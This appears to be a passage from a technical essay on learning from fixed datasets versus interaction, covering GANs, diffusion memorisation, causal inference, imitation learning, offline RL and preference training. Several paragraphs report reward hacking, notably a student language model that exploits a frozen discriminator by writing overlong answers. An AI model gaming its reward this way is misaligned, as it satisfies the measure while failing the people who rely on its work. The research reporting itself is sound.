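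Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, found that feedback in such a system can continue but stop being useful. In their system, a frozen network converts each picture into numbers, a random transformation chosen once at the start mixes those numbers, and the discriminator judges the result. Image quality improved quickly and then slowly got worse, even though the discriminator still confidently separated real from generated pictures. When Li and colleagues replaced the transformation with a newly drawn one, the gap between the discriminator's average scores for real and generated pictures fell from about 5 to about 0. The generator and discriminator had adapted to that one transformation. Redrawing it every 5,000 steps prevented the decline, although this gave the discriminator a new view of the same data without adding any new data about the world.

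Language models choose discrete words, so the gradient cannot pass from the discriminator back to the generator. Developers instead use the discriminator's score as a reward and train the language model by reinforcement learning. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to about 200,000 prompts and trained smaller models to write answers that a discriminator could not tell from GPT-5-Chat's. On held-out prompts, a smaller model with 14 billion weights scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after directly imitating the stored answers, and 52.1 after adversarial training. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

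In another run, Chi and colleagues trained the discriminator beforehand and then froze it. Within about 300 steps, the student was exploiting a weakness in the discriminator by producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike the teacher's. This did not happen over thousands of steps when the discriminator continued to learn. Feedback that changes during training therefore makes a practical difference, even when GPT-5-Chat's stored answers are the same in both runs.

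*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most interesting evidence for defending GANs against the charge. In this study, a language model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A second language model, the judge, receives the task and the answer but not the reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer came from a stored set of correct ones. This estimate is the first model's only reward, and the two models train together. The study compares this method with direct fine-tuning on the stored answers and with reinforcement learning that uses rewards from a program that checks correctness. The table shows each method's score on new problems as a share of the maximum.

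| Task | Direct fine-tuning | Checking program as reward | Judge as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two four-digit numbers | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.949 |
| Arithmetic puzzles solved in code | 0.449 | 0.858 | 0.878 |
| Working out a molecule's formula from a text code | 0.945 | 0.679 | 0.816 |

On multiplication, the same fixed answers were almost useless for imitation but nearly sufficient for adversarial training. The answers contained products but no working, so the model had to try out lines of reasoning, and the judge gave higher scores to those that ended in a plausible product. A fixed dataset can therefore help a model learn a procedure that the dataset doesn't contain, provided that training includes the model's own attempts.

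The comparison does not isolate the effect of interaction, because direct fine-tuning on products alone also gives the model no practice reasoning before it answers. The models were already capable language models before this training, and the runs with a judge lasted longer than the others. Direct fine-tuning did best on the molecule task, where Bou and colleagues suspect that explicit reasoning matters less.

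The judge must also be able to infer what makes an answer good. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix faulty programs, using a discriminator that compared its corrections with human ones. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but did not fix more programs. When that score was multiplied by the result of running the program on tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. A discriminator can learn from the stored examples that human edits are small, but it is much harder to infer from them whether a new program works. Running the program shows whether it works in the cases tested.

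### Adversarial training changes the inputs

Researchers found that a tiny change to a photograph, often invisible to people, could make a network mislabel it with great confidence. Adversarial training uses such "adversarial examples" to make a classifier harder to fool. Despite the similar name, it does not train a generator as a GAN does. Goodfellow and colleagues were already warning in 2014 that people confused adversarial examples with GANs.

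Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the stored pictures. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst losses that small changes can cause:

min_θ (1/N) Σ max_{δ∈S} loss(θ; x_i + δ, y_i)

Here x_i is a stored picture, y_i is its label, and δ is a change from the set S of permitted changes, for example those that alter no pixel by more than 2%. The program approximates the inner maximum by taking a few steps along the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeping δ within S. It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights, using the altered picture and the original label, and repeats this with other pictures.

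Adversarial training changes each stored example in the most harmful way permitted, so the input that a classifier trains on depends on its current weights. For example, a classifier with two inputs computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts "tiger" if the score is positive. One stored tiger has the inputs (1, 0.1), and each input may change by at most 0.2. With weights (1, 5), the most harmful change lowers both inputs, to (0.8, −0.1), which reduces the score from 1.5 to 0.3. With weights (1, −5), the most harmful change to the same tiger lowers the first input and raises the second, giving (0.8, 0.3) and a score of −0.7.

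In ordinary training, the second input is useful evidence, because a positive w₂ raises this tiger's score by 0.1w₂. Under the worst permitted change, a positive w₂ lowers the score by the same amount, and a negative w₂ of the same size lowers it even more. Adversarial training therefore pushes w₂ towards zero, and the classifier relies on the first input, which small changes cannot reverse.

In adversarial training, the classifier's weights affect its training inputs, as a policy's weights do in reinforcement learning. But nobody makes new observations of tigers or asks a person what the altered picture shows. The label comes from the stored example, and the engineer has decided in advance that no change in S can make it wrong. If two species differed only by a faint stripe that a permitted change could erase, adversarial training would teach the classifier a wrong label, and the procedure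 could not detect the mistake. People could correct it by relabelling the altered pictures, but the usual procedure doesn't include that step, so it uses a fixed dataset intensively, with a fixed rule about what may change.

### Diffusion models learn by regression

A diffusion model's training involves less feedback than either of these methods. The program takes a stored picture, adds random noise, and trains a network to say what noise it added. In the version that Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied, a stored picture x_i at noise time t becomes

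x_i(t) = e^(−t) x_i + √(1 − e^(−2t)) ξ

where ξ is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel. At t = 0 the picture is untouched, and at large t almost nothing but noise is left. If ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise, the loss is

L_t(θ) = (1/n) Σ E_ξ ‖ε_θ(x_i(t), t) − ξ‖²

averaged over different values of t. This is regression, the fitting of a function to known numerical answers. The weights θ appear only in the prediction, as they did in the photograph sorter's loss. The network never trains on a picture that it generated. New noise arrives at every step, so in a narrow sense the inputs are endless. But it comes from a random number generator whose properties the engineers chose, which makes it a fixed source with nothing to reveal about cats or tigers.

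To see what a perfect fit would do, take a dataset with just two "pictures", the numbers −1 and +1. Leave out the shrinking factor e^(−t) and simply add noise with standard deviation *s*. Given a noisy number x, the denoiser that minimises the squared error returns the average of the two possible originals, weighted by how probable each is. The odds of +1 against −1 are

exp(−(x − 1)²/2s²) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2s²) = exp(2x/s²)

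and the weighted average works out as tanh(x/s²), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1.

At x = 0.3 and s = 1, the best denoiser returns about 0.29, because that much noise leaves the original very uncertain. At s = 0.5 it returns about 0.83, and at s = 0.1 it returns 1 to many decimal places. As the noise vanishes, the output approaches +1 for every positive x and −1 for every negative x.

To generate an example, the program starts from a noisy number, uses the denoiser to predict the clean original, moves part of the way there, and repeats this at a lower noise level. If it starts at 0.3 with s = 1 and each step halves both the noise level and the remaining gap to the prediction, the number stays at about 0.30 after the first step, then rises to about 0.56, 0.78 and 0.89, and continues towards 1. It never stops at 0.5, even if 0.5 is a plausible value in the world that the two examples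 came from. Likewise, a denoiser that perfectly fitted a folder of photographs would generate only photographs from the folder.

### Why diffusion models produce new pictures

Trained diffusion models produce new pictures, so they evidently do not fit their data perfectly. To find out why, Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks with about four million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale portraits of celebrities. At intervals they generated 10,000 faces and counted a face as memorised if its distance from the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

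The model began to generate good faces after about 100,000 gradient steps, regardless of the number of training pictures. Memorised faces began to appear after roughly 300 steps per training picture, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and nearly ten million for 32,768. Between these two points, the model produced good faces without copying the training pictures.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether a model memorises a small dataset sooner because it sees each picture more often. They used every training picture at every step, so after a given number of steps all models had seen each of their pictures equally often. Larger datasets still delayed memorisation in the same proportion.

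Their explanation is that a neural network learns smooth functions before jagged ones. In the example with two numbers, the best denoiser at s = 0.1 has a slope of 1/s², or 100, at x = 0. A network in training first finds a gentler curve, which also returns values between −1 and +1. With thousands of faces, the smooth part reflects what faces have in common, and the steep parts mark the positions of individual training pictures. If engineers stop training before the network learns the steep parts, it generates faces that were not in the dataset. If the dataset is large enough for the size of the network, the network cannot represent all the steep parts and does not memorise even with unlimited training. Bonnaire and colleagues also proved that the same two stages occur in a simplified model.

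The experiments used small pictures and networks with 1 million to 16 million weights, and Bonnaire and colleagues note that other researchers have recovered training pictures from well-known systems such as Stable Diffusion. The general result still undermines one version of the charge, because it shows that learning from a fixed dataset does not limit a model to copying its examples. But the new faces come from the old ones and from the network's tendency to learn smooth functions. Making them required no feedback from the world, and nobody has checked whether a person with such a face exists.

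### Generating in steps and learning from feedback

Generating a picture with a diffusion model can look like learning by trial and error, because the program improves on its previous attempt dozens or hundreds of times. In the example that went from 0.30 to 0.89, each output became the next input, so the denoiser was in a sense responding to its own results.

But the denoiser remained the function tanh(x/s²) throughout. If the program generates a million pictures this way, its weights do not change, and producing a hand with six fingers does not make the same error less likely in the next picture. The program runs a fixed model in a loop, and a language model that writes one token at a time has a similar loop. In both cases, the loop becomes part of learning only if something evaluates the results and the program changes its weights in response.

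Reinforcement learning can add this to a diffusion model. The state is the current noisy picture, the action is the slightly less noisy picture that the model produces from it, and the reward is a score for the finished picture. If each step adds a little random noise of standard deviation σ to the network's prediction μ_θ, the logarithm of the step's probability is, up to a constant,

−‖x_next − μ_θ(x)‖² / 2σ²

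The policy gradient multiplies the gradient of this expression by the reward. The result is a squared error, as in ordinary diffusion training, but the model produced both x and x_next, and the reward determines how much each example counts. If the model starts out producing −1 and +1 equally often and only +1 is rewarded, the share of +1 grows during training, so the dataset is no longer fixed.

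Such training still depends on what the model produces at the start. If the reward were for numbers near 0.5, the perfectly fitted model would almost never produce one, so the estimated gradient would usually be zero. The source of the reward also matters. A frozen reward model is based only on past ratings, but if a diffusion model proposed molecules and a laboratory made and measured them, the measurements could contradict the original data.

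A discriminator can also be combined with a reward that comes from interaction. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a model that produces chords in response to its input. Its training combines a reward for the musical task with one from a discriminator that learns to distinguish its chords from those in a dataset, because the task reward alone leaves room for unrealistic shortcuts. The input is fixed when such a model accompanies a recording, but a human musician may play something different in response to the chords, which changes the model's later input.

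### Letting the discriminator ask questions

*Generalizing GANs* (Groß, Gu and colleagues, 2017) changes the GAN so that it interacts with its source of data. The paper starts from the Turing test, in which a human interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. A GAN's discriminator has a similar task, but it receives finished samples and cannot ask questions. In the paper's method, called Turing Learning, the discriminator can act on the process that produces the samples.

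The first experiment used a simulated animal with four internal states, each with its own speed. The animal's movement between states depended on whether a stimulus was low or high. In the first state, a high stimulus gave the animal a one in ten chance per time step of reaching the second. If the stimulus then stayed high, the animal returned immediately to the first state. It could reach the third state only if the stimulus switched to low at once and stayed low for a while, and reaching the fourth required another well-timed switch. The task was to find the three unknown speeds and the two probabilities that governed the animal's movement between states.

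In the interactive version, the discriminator received the animal's speed and set the stimulus at each of 100 time steps. In two passive versions, the stimulus switched at random about once every ten steps. The discriminator in one of these also received the stimulus as input. Over 20 runs of each version, only the interactive one found all five values accurately. Its discriminators had learned to switch the stimulus as soon as the animal changed state, which let them observe states that a random sequence rarely reached.

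The second experiment used a simulated robot that had no information about where its eight distance sensors were. The discriminator controlled the wheels and read the sensors while the robot moved among obstacles. Again, only the interactive version correctly inferred which way the sensors pointed, but no version accurately estimated their distances from the robot's centre.

Groß and colleagues then tested whether the discriminator's reactions mattered or only the kind of movements it made. The best discriminators controlled the robot in 2,000 trials and judged correctly 69.45% of the time. In another 2,000 trials, the robot repeated the recorded movements regardless of what its sensors detected, and accuracy fell to 58.60%. Guessing would give 50%, so the recorded movements still helped, but movements that responded to what the robot had just sensed helped more.

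Both experiments took place in simulated worlds with fixed rules, even though the source was not fixed. Groß and colleagues do not think a discriminator always needs to interact, and say it may not need to for realistic photographs. But they suggest that a discriminator that could request more pictures from the same generator might prevent the repetition Arora and Zhang found.

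## Theorems on what acting adds to observing

Groß and colleagues' discriminators inferred more about a simulated animal when they controlled the stimulus than when they only observed. Such an experiment does not show whether a better passive method would have done as well. For some questions, theorems prove that no passive method could. Certain facts cannot be inferred from any amount of observed data, and others can be, but only from far more examples than a learner that acts would need.

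### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The first is association, where seeing one thing changes what we should believe about another, as when a symptom suggests a disease. The second is intervention, or what would happen if somebody acted, such as "Would an aspirin cure this headache?" The third is the counterfactual, or what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, such as "Was it the aspirin that stopped the headache?"

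Pearl writes an association as P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where X is observed to be x. An intervention is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets X to x. A counterfactual is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives a football example in which the three levels produce three different numbers. A player near the goal shoots if fit but not if injured. A shot scores only if the player is fit and the goalkeeper is not. Each is fit half the time, independently of the other. An analyst has match records that list positions, shots and goals but not fitness.

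Suppose the player is fit in 200 of 400 attacks near the goal and shoots in each of them. In the other 200, the player is injured and does not shoot. The goalkeeper is unfit for 100 of the 200 shots, and only those score, so a recorded shot has a probability of 1/2 of scoring. If the coach ordered a shot in every attack, the player would always miss when injured, so 400 shots would produce 100 goals, a probability of 1/4. In the attacks where the player did not shoot, a shot would have had a probability of 0 of scoring, because the player was injured in all of them.

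The numbers differ because fitness is a confounder, a hidden common cause of both the decision to shoot and the result of the shot. Collecting more records does not help, because a different world could produce the same records. Schulte and Poupart also describe a world in which fitness affects only the decision to shoot, and any shot beats an unfit goalkeeper.

| | Injured players always miss | Injured players score as often as fit ones |
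|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded shots that score | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share that would score if the coach ordered every shot | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that a shot would have scored where the player did not shoot | 0 | 1/2 |

In both worlds, players shoot in half of the attacks and score from half of their shots, so a program that fitted the records perfectly would have no grounds for preferring either world. This is exactly Pearl's complaint about curve fitting. A coach who ordered 100 shots could soon tell the worlds apart, because about 25 would go in if injured players always miss and about 50 if they don't.

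Records can be enough if the analyst also has the right background knowledge. Suppose they did list fitness, and injured players occasionally took a shot. The analyst could then work out the success rate for fit players (1/2) and for injured players (0), and weight each by how common that group is. The result is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4, the correct answer for ordered shots. In symbols,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

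where z is fitness. Pearl gives this formula for the case where z is the only common cause of x and y, and notes that the data cannot test that assumption. The analyst has to know it from somewhere else.

Experiments have a limit too. Pearl points out that nobody can re-run a trial on the patients who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. Suppose that half of the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. The trial results would be the same in both cases, but a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it only in the first.

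### Pearl's answer on reinforcement learning

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee place supervised learning at the level of association and reinforcement learning at the level of intervention, which seems to support the common reply. Pearl (2019) is more guarded in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, where he considers whether reinforcement learning can predict the effects of interventions as well as an explicit causal model can, and answers with "a qualified YES". A learner that acts during training can infer the consequences of the actions it tried, "but ONLY those interventions". To predict the effect of an action it never tried, it needs a causal model, a description of which variables influence which.

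Pearl's example has three variables. During training, a program can set Z and observe what happens to X and Y. It never sets X, but now it needs the effect of X on Y. With one causal structure, it can calculate this from what it has:

P(y | do(x)) = P(y, x | do(z)) / P(x | do(z))

For example, suppose a program runs a greenhouse. Z is the sprinkler, X is whether the soil is moist, and Y is whether the seedlings thrive. The program turns the sprinkler on over 100 beds. The soil becomes moist in 80 of them, and the seedlings thrive in 60 of those 80. The formula gives 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. If someone later installs pipes that keep the soil moist, seedlings should thrive in about three out of four beds, even though the program has never controlled moisture directly.

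The right-hand side is the share of moist beds that thrive. It equals the effect of moisture only if the sprinkler helps seedlings through moisture alone and nothing hidden affects both moisture and growth. It also matters that the program, rather than a gardener, set the sprinkler. A gardener might have watered strong seedlings more, and watered less where rain leaked through the roof. A bed watered despite a leak would then probably contain strong seedlings, so the moist beds in the gardener's records would do well partly because their seedlings were already strong.

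Pearl also gives a structure in which no algorithm can work out the effect of X from experiments on Z, so somebody has to set X itself. The greenhouse would have this problem if some beds had clay soil, which held more water and also more nutrients. The moist beds would more often be clay beds, and the figure of 0.75 would mix the effects of moisture and clay. The program's data could look the same with or without the clay, so it cannot determine whether its sprinkler experiments are enough unless it has a causal model.

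Neural networks often predict the effects of untried actions by assuming that similar actions have similar effects. A driving program that has tried steering angles of 10 and 12 degrees, for example, will produce an estimate for 11. The assumption is usually safe for steering, but it doesn't help a network predict the effects of acting on pipes from the effects of acting on sprinklers.

### Why a learner's own actions are easier to interpret

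An intervention removes whatever influences would normally determine an action. If the learner already observes all of those influences, removing them makes no difference to its predictions. Schulte and Poupart prove that in this case

P(y | o, a) = P(y | o, do(a))

where o is what the learner observes and a is the action. They argue that online reinforcement learning meets the condition, because a program that learns from its own actions has access to everything those actions were based on. In the football example, a player who knows when they are fit scores from half of the shots they take when fit, and would score at the same rate if the coach ordered those shots.

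People do not always know why they act. Schulte and Poupart discuss a gambler whose drinking influences the choice of bets, perhaps without the gambler noticing. They think a program is unlikely to have this problem, because its interface defines which inputs can influence its outputs.

Offline learning is different because somebody else chose the actions, possibly for reasons that the log leaves out, as the airline's record of prices and sales left out the holiday season. But not every fixed dataset has this problem. Both players in a game of Go see the whole board, and so does anyone who reads the record of the game. Schulte and Poupart therefore count the human games that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from as unconfounded. Whether a stored log is misleading about causes depends on whether it includes the reasons for the actions in it, not on its size or age.

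Even online learners need more than observed frequencies to answer some counterfactual questions. For example, a fit player near the goal decides not to shoot, and a moment later the team scores. The goal shows that the goalkeeper was unfit, so the earlier shot would have gone in. Without that hindsight, the learner would put the shot's chance of scoring at 1/2. To revise that estimate to 1, the learner needs a model in which an unfit goalkeeper stays unfit from one moment to the next.

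### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

Pearl's hierarchy does not prevent a model trained on a fixed dataset from discovering causes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues showed this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They trained agents entirely on stored records of an expert's experiments, and the agents then carried out successful experiments of their own.

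Each episode had five variables, A to E, connected by a new random network of causes. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed what changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the action that best achieved it. The agent learned to predict the expert's actions, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. In every training network, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to change E, so the agent had to discover and use a connection that no training record contained.

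The agent set the variables one by one, as the expert had, and then earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever earlier action produced the highest value of E, or relying on correlations. Lampinen and colleagues also tried ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. A cue indicated which five, and the agent learned to experiment on just those, even in combinations absent from its training data.

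They then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that was trained only to predict text. In the task, one property of an object (colour, shape or texture) determined which choice earned a reward, and the model had to identify that property by experimenting. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three properties ever determined the reward. The model could extend the strategy to the third property only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

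None of this contradicts Pearl's theorem. Lampinen and colleagues write that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational," and the results of an experiment remain experimental evidence when someone else reads about them. The agent also needed to act during the test, since a follow-up found that watching the variables without setting them was not enough. It learned how to experiment from the stored records, then discovered through its own experiments that D affected E. It did not need new weights for this, because it kept the results in its memory during the episode. A fixed model trained on a fixed dataset can therefore discover a new causal connection if it can act.

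The experiments were small. The networks had no feedback loops, the agents had few actions to choose from, and the expert's records were unlimited, so no agent trained on the same episode twice. Lampinen and colleagues say they are not suggesting that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect agents with some active training to develop more robust strategies.

### Choosing which examples to label

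Acting can also save effort when passive data would eventually be enough. The theorems about this in the rest of this section concern fixed datasets and fixed sources, and all assume a fixed world.

Suppose a glue fails above a certain temperature, which lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and each test shows only whether the glue held. A learner that chooses its own tests can begin at 0.5. If the glue holds there, the threshold must be higher, so the next test is at 0.75. Each test halves the remaining interval, and after ten tests its length is 1/2¹⁰, or just under 0.001.

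If the test temperatures arrive at random, the learner has to wait for some to fall close to the threshold. After 1,000 random tests, the nearest one on each side is on average about 0.001 away. The number of tests needed to locate the threshold to within ε grows like log₂(1/ε) if the learner chooses them and like 1/ε if they are random. For a precision of one millionth, that means 20 chosen tests or roughly a million random ones.

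The saving comes from choosing each test based on earlier results, which a fixed source by definition does not allow. Randomness matters less, since an engineer who listed evenly spaced temperatures beforehand would still need 999 tests to divide the scale into intervals of 0.001.

The example assumes a single sharp threshold, tests that never give a wrong result, and a learner that can test any temperature. Without such structure, the learner may gain very little by choosing its tests. If a prize is in one of 1,000 identical boxes, each look rules out only one box, so the learner needs about 500 looks on average, whatever order it opens the boxes in.

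### Copying an expert's actions

Engineers often train a program to copy an expert, for example by recording how a person steers a car and fitting a network to the recorded positions and actions. This is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset. But once the program drives, its own actions determine which positions the car reaches.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed how this affects errors. Suppose the program chooses wrongly 1% of the time in positions the expert reaches, and the task has 100 steps. If its mistakes had no further effect, it would make about one. But a mistake may take the car to the edge of the road, where the expert never drove, so the demonstrations give no guidance and the program may keep making mistakes until the end. The classical bound on the number of mistakes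 is T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate, which gives 100² × 0.01 = 100 in this example.

A bound of 100 mistakes in 100 steps guarantees nothing, but mistakes can still compound. If the program never recovers from its first mistake, the probability that it is in error at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summed over 100 steps, this gives about 37 wrong actions on average.

Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The program first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then drives, and the expert states what the right action would have been in each position it reached. These corrections go into the dataset, the program trains again on all of it, and the cycle repeats. They prove a bound of

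uTε + O(1)

where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The number u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the first term is 1 × 100 × 0.01, or one mistake.

The two bounds are not quite comparable, because ε in the second is the error rate in positions the learner reaches. Those may be harder than the expert's, so ε could well be more than 1%. The value of u depends on the task. If a single mistake sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. The method also needs an expert available throughout training, and the proof assumes a strongly convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), which deep networks do not have.

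The expert's demonstrations are a fixed source. If the expert never drives to the edge of the road, recording more demonstrations will not show the learner how to get back from it. In DAgger, the learner gets new labels for the situations its mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

### A smaller gap than the classical bound suggests

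Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that stored demonstrations are less of a handicap than this comparison implies. They studied a program trained with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that the photograph sorter used, and proved that with probability at least 1 − δ its shortfall in reward compared with the expert is at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies that the program could end up with, and R is the largest possible total reward. The number of steps appears only through R. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T, and a task twice as long needs about twice as many demonstrations for the same shortfall. Under the classical analysis it would need four times as many.

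The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. Until the program first departs from what the expert would do, it is in the same positions as the expert. The probability that it departs somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so the expert's stored runs are a fair test of it. At worst, a run with a departure loses the whole reward R, and this loss happens at most once per run.

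The theorem shows that demonstrations reduce the share of flawed runs faster than the classical argument allowed. It does not make a program with a 1% error rate at every step any safer, since about 63% of its 100-step runs will still contain a mistake.

Foster and colleagues assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the expert's policy is among those the program could learn. The linear growth also requires the program to use the same weights at every step, as most neural networks do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the number of possible policies grows with the length of the task, so the quadratic growth returns and an expert's corrections can help. If the expert acts partly at random, the growth can be quadratic even with shared weights.

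They also prove a lower bound that applies to interactive methods too. For some tasks with only two states and two actions, every method has a shortfall of at least a constant times T/n, even if the expert corrects the learner and mistakes are easy to recover from. Therefore, no way of using corrections can improve on stored demonstrations for every task that meets the assumptions.

In the experiments, a program learned to control a simulated walking figure and to play the Atari game Beamrider by copying an expert. Its shortfall, as a share of the expert's reward, did not grow with the length of the task. The shortfall did grow when the task was to close open brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attribute to longer strings requiring a more complicated expert. The result is relevant to language models because they train with the same loss and reuse the same weights at every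 word. But people do not write deterministically, and it is doubtful that any network can represent exactly how everyone on the web writes.

Interaction still has provable advantages in particular cases. In one construction, the learner is copying one of two possible experts, and a certain state reveals which. The expert never visits that state, so no demonstration contains the information, and DAgger does not deliberately visit it either. A learner that does needs only a handful of episodes. In another construction, the expert's first move follows a very complicated rule, but a poor first move is easy to recover from. A learner with only demonstrations has to learn the rule, while one that receives corrections can skip it and learn the recovery. Foster and colleagues call these constructions somewhat contrived, though they expect interaction to help in practice for some problems.

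### Estimating a policy's value from a stored log

The gap can be far larger when the aim is to predict how much reward a new policy would earn. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* under assumptions that seem favorable to the offline learner. A list of d numbers, called features, describes each state and action. At every step, the value of any policy is exactly a weighted sum of those features, and the log covers all directions of the feature space equally well.

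In supervised learning, which corresponds to a one-step task, these assumptions are enough for accurate predictions from a modest number of examples. For a task with H steps and d features, Wang and colleagues show that any offline method may need on the order of (d/2)^H examples to estimate the policy's value even roughly. With 20 features and ten steps, that is ten billion examples.

The proof uses a task in which small errors multiply. With these numbers, each of the ten steps has ten ordinary states and one special state. The log contains only ordinary states, but the policy visits only special states. At each step, the features make the special state's value √10 times a value that the learner has to estimate from ordinary states. An error at the last step therefore grows by a factor of √10 ten times, or 100,000 in total.

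At the last step, an ordinary state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with nearly equal probability. The average of these rewards is exactly 0 in one version of the task and 0.00001 in the other, while the policy's total reward is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. Nothing else in the log distinguishes the two versions, and detecting a bias this small takes about ten billion recorded rewards. A learner that could run the policy could tell them apart in one run, because it would receive a total of 0 or 1.

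The log leaves out exactly the states that matter, but in a one-step task good coverage of the features would have made up for that. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for logs that come from following an actual policy, under a somewhat weaker assumption about the features. They also point out that, in the setting of the main theorem, a method that collects its own runs can find a near-optimal policy with only polynomially many examples.

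This result describes the worst case for fixed datasets. Wang and colleagues also give conditions under which offline learning works well. One is that the new policy leads to situations similar to those in the log, as a treatment plan might if it stays close to what doctors already do. Another is a stronger condition on the features, which ensures that looking one step ahead from any weighted sum of them gives another weighted sum.

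Some tasks are also much easier to learn from a log than by acting. A learner guessing the ten-digit code to a lock needs about five billion attempts on average, but if the log includes one record of somebody opening it, the learner can copy the code and open the lock on its first attempt.

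## Whether data a model makes for itself contains anything new

A learner that tries a code on a lock finds out whether the code opens it, which is a fact about the lock. Many models now train on data generated inside a computer, with nothing outside it responding. For example, a language model writes answers and another model scores them, or a program plays both sides of a board game. A critic can object that such data are only the old data in a new form, and a theorem from information theory seems to prove the critic right.

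### The data processing inequality

Suppose half of a clinic's patients have an infection, and a test for it gives the correct result 90% of the time. Before the test, the uncertainty about a patient is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Afterwards, about 0.47 bits remain on average, so the result carries about 0.53 bits of information about the infection. This quantity is the mutual information, I(X; Y), where X is the infection and Y is the test result.

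Now suppose a program computes some output Z from Y and has no other access to X. The data processing inequality is

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The program might write a long report on the patient or simulate a thousand further tests. Whatever it does, its output cannot carry more than 0.53 bits about whether this patient is infected. The simulated results add no evidence because they all derive from the one real result. A second real test, with errors independent of the first, would raise the total to about 0.74 bits.

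The inequality applies only if Z depends on X through Y alone. It does not limit what the slot machine program can learn from its next 100 pulls, because the machine determines which of them pay. It does apply to the pictures a GAN generates and to the responses a language model writes for a frozen reward model.

### Two ways to learn from the same preferences

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies the inequality to preference training. Developers can fit a language model directly to people's stored choices between responses, or they can first fit a reward model to those choices and then train the language model by reinforcement learning on responses it writes itself. The second method usually works better, even though, by the inequality, the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the stored choices do, and the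 new responses add none.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and people preferred A in 75 of 100 comparisons. The direct method uses the logarithm of an answer's probability as its score. The predicted chance that people prefer A is then

sigmoid(log π(A) − log π(B)) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

which fits the data best at π(A) = 0.75. The longer method first finds two rewards that differ by log 3, or about 1.10, because sigmoid(1.10) is 0.75. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy, a bonus for varied answers. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, so A is three times as probable as B and π(A) is again 0.75.

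Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the reward models can express exactly the same scoring rules as the policies and both methods find their exact optimum. A similar theorem covers training that penalises the model for moving away from its original version. The condition about scoring rules is fairly realistic, because developers often build both models from the same network.

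They prove another equivalence for a form of self-play in which a model learns to prefer human demonstrations to its own responses. In the simplest version, the average gradient is the same as in ordinary imitation of the demonstrations. The model's own responses contribute a policy gradient in which every response earns a reward of 1, and equal rewards do not, on average, make any response more probable.

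### Why the longer method still worked better

Swamy and colleagues trained language models to write summaries and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge the summaries. Both methods used the same starting model, human choices, optimiser and number of gradient steps. In the longer method, the current model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the language model trained on the best and the worst.

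The longer method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap was about the same with only part of the preference data. The longer method also improved a model that had already trained directly on the same choices, though the process added no new human judgement.

Nearly tripling the training set with summaries of additional texts barely helped, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come simply from training on more of the model's own samples. The advantage also persisted when all the summaries in the preference data came from a single model, so it doesn't seem to depend on reward models making better use of varied data.

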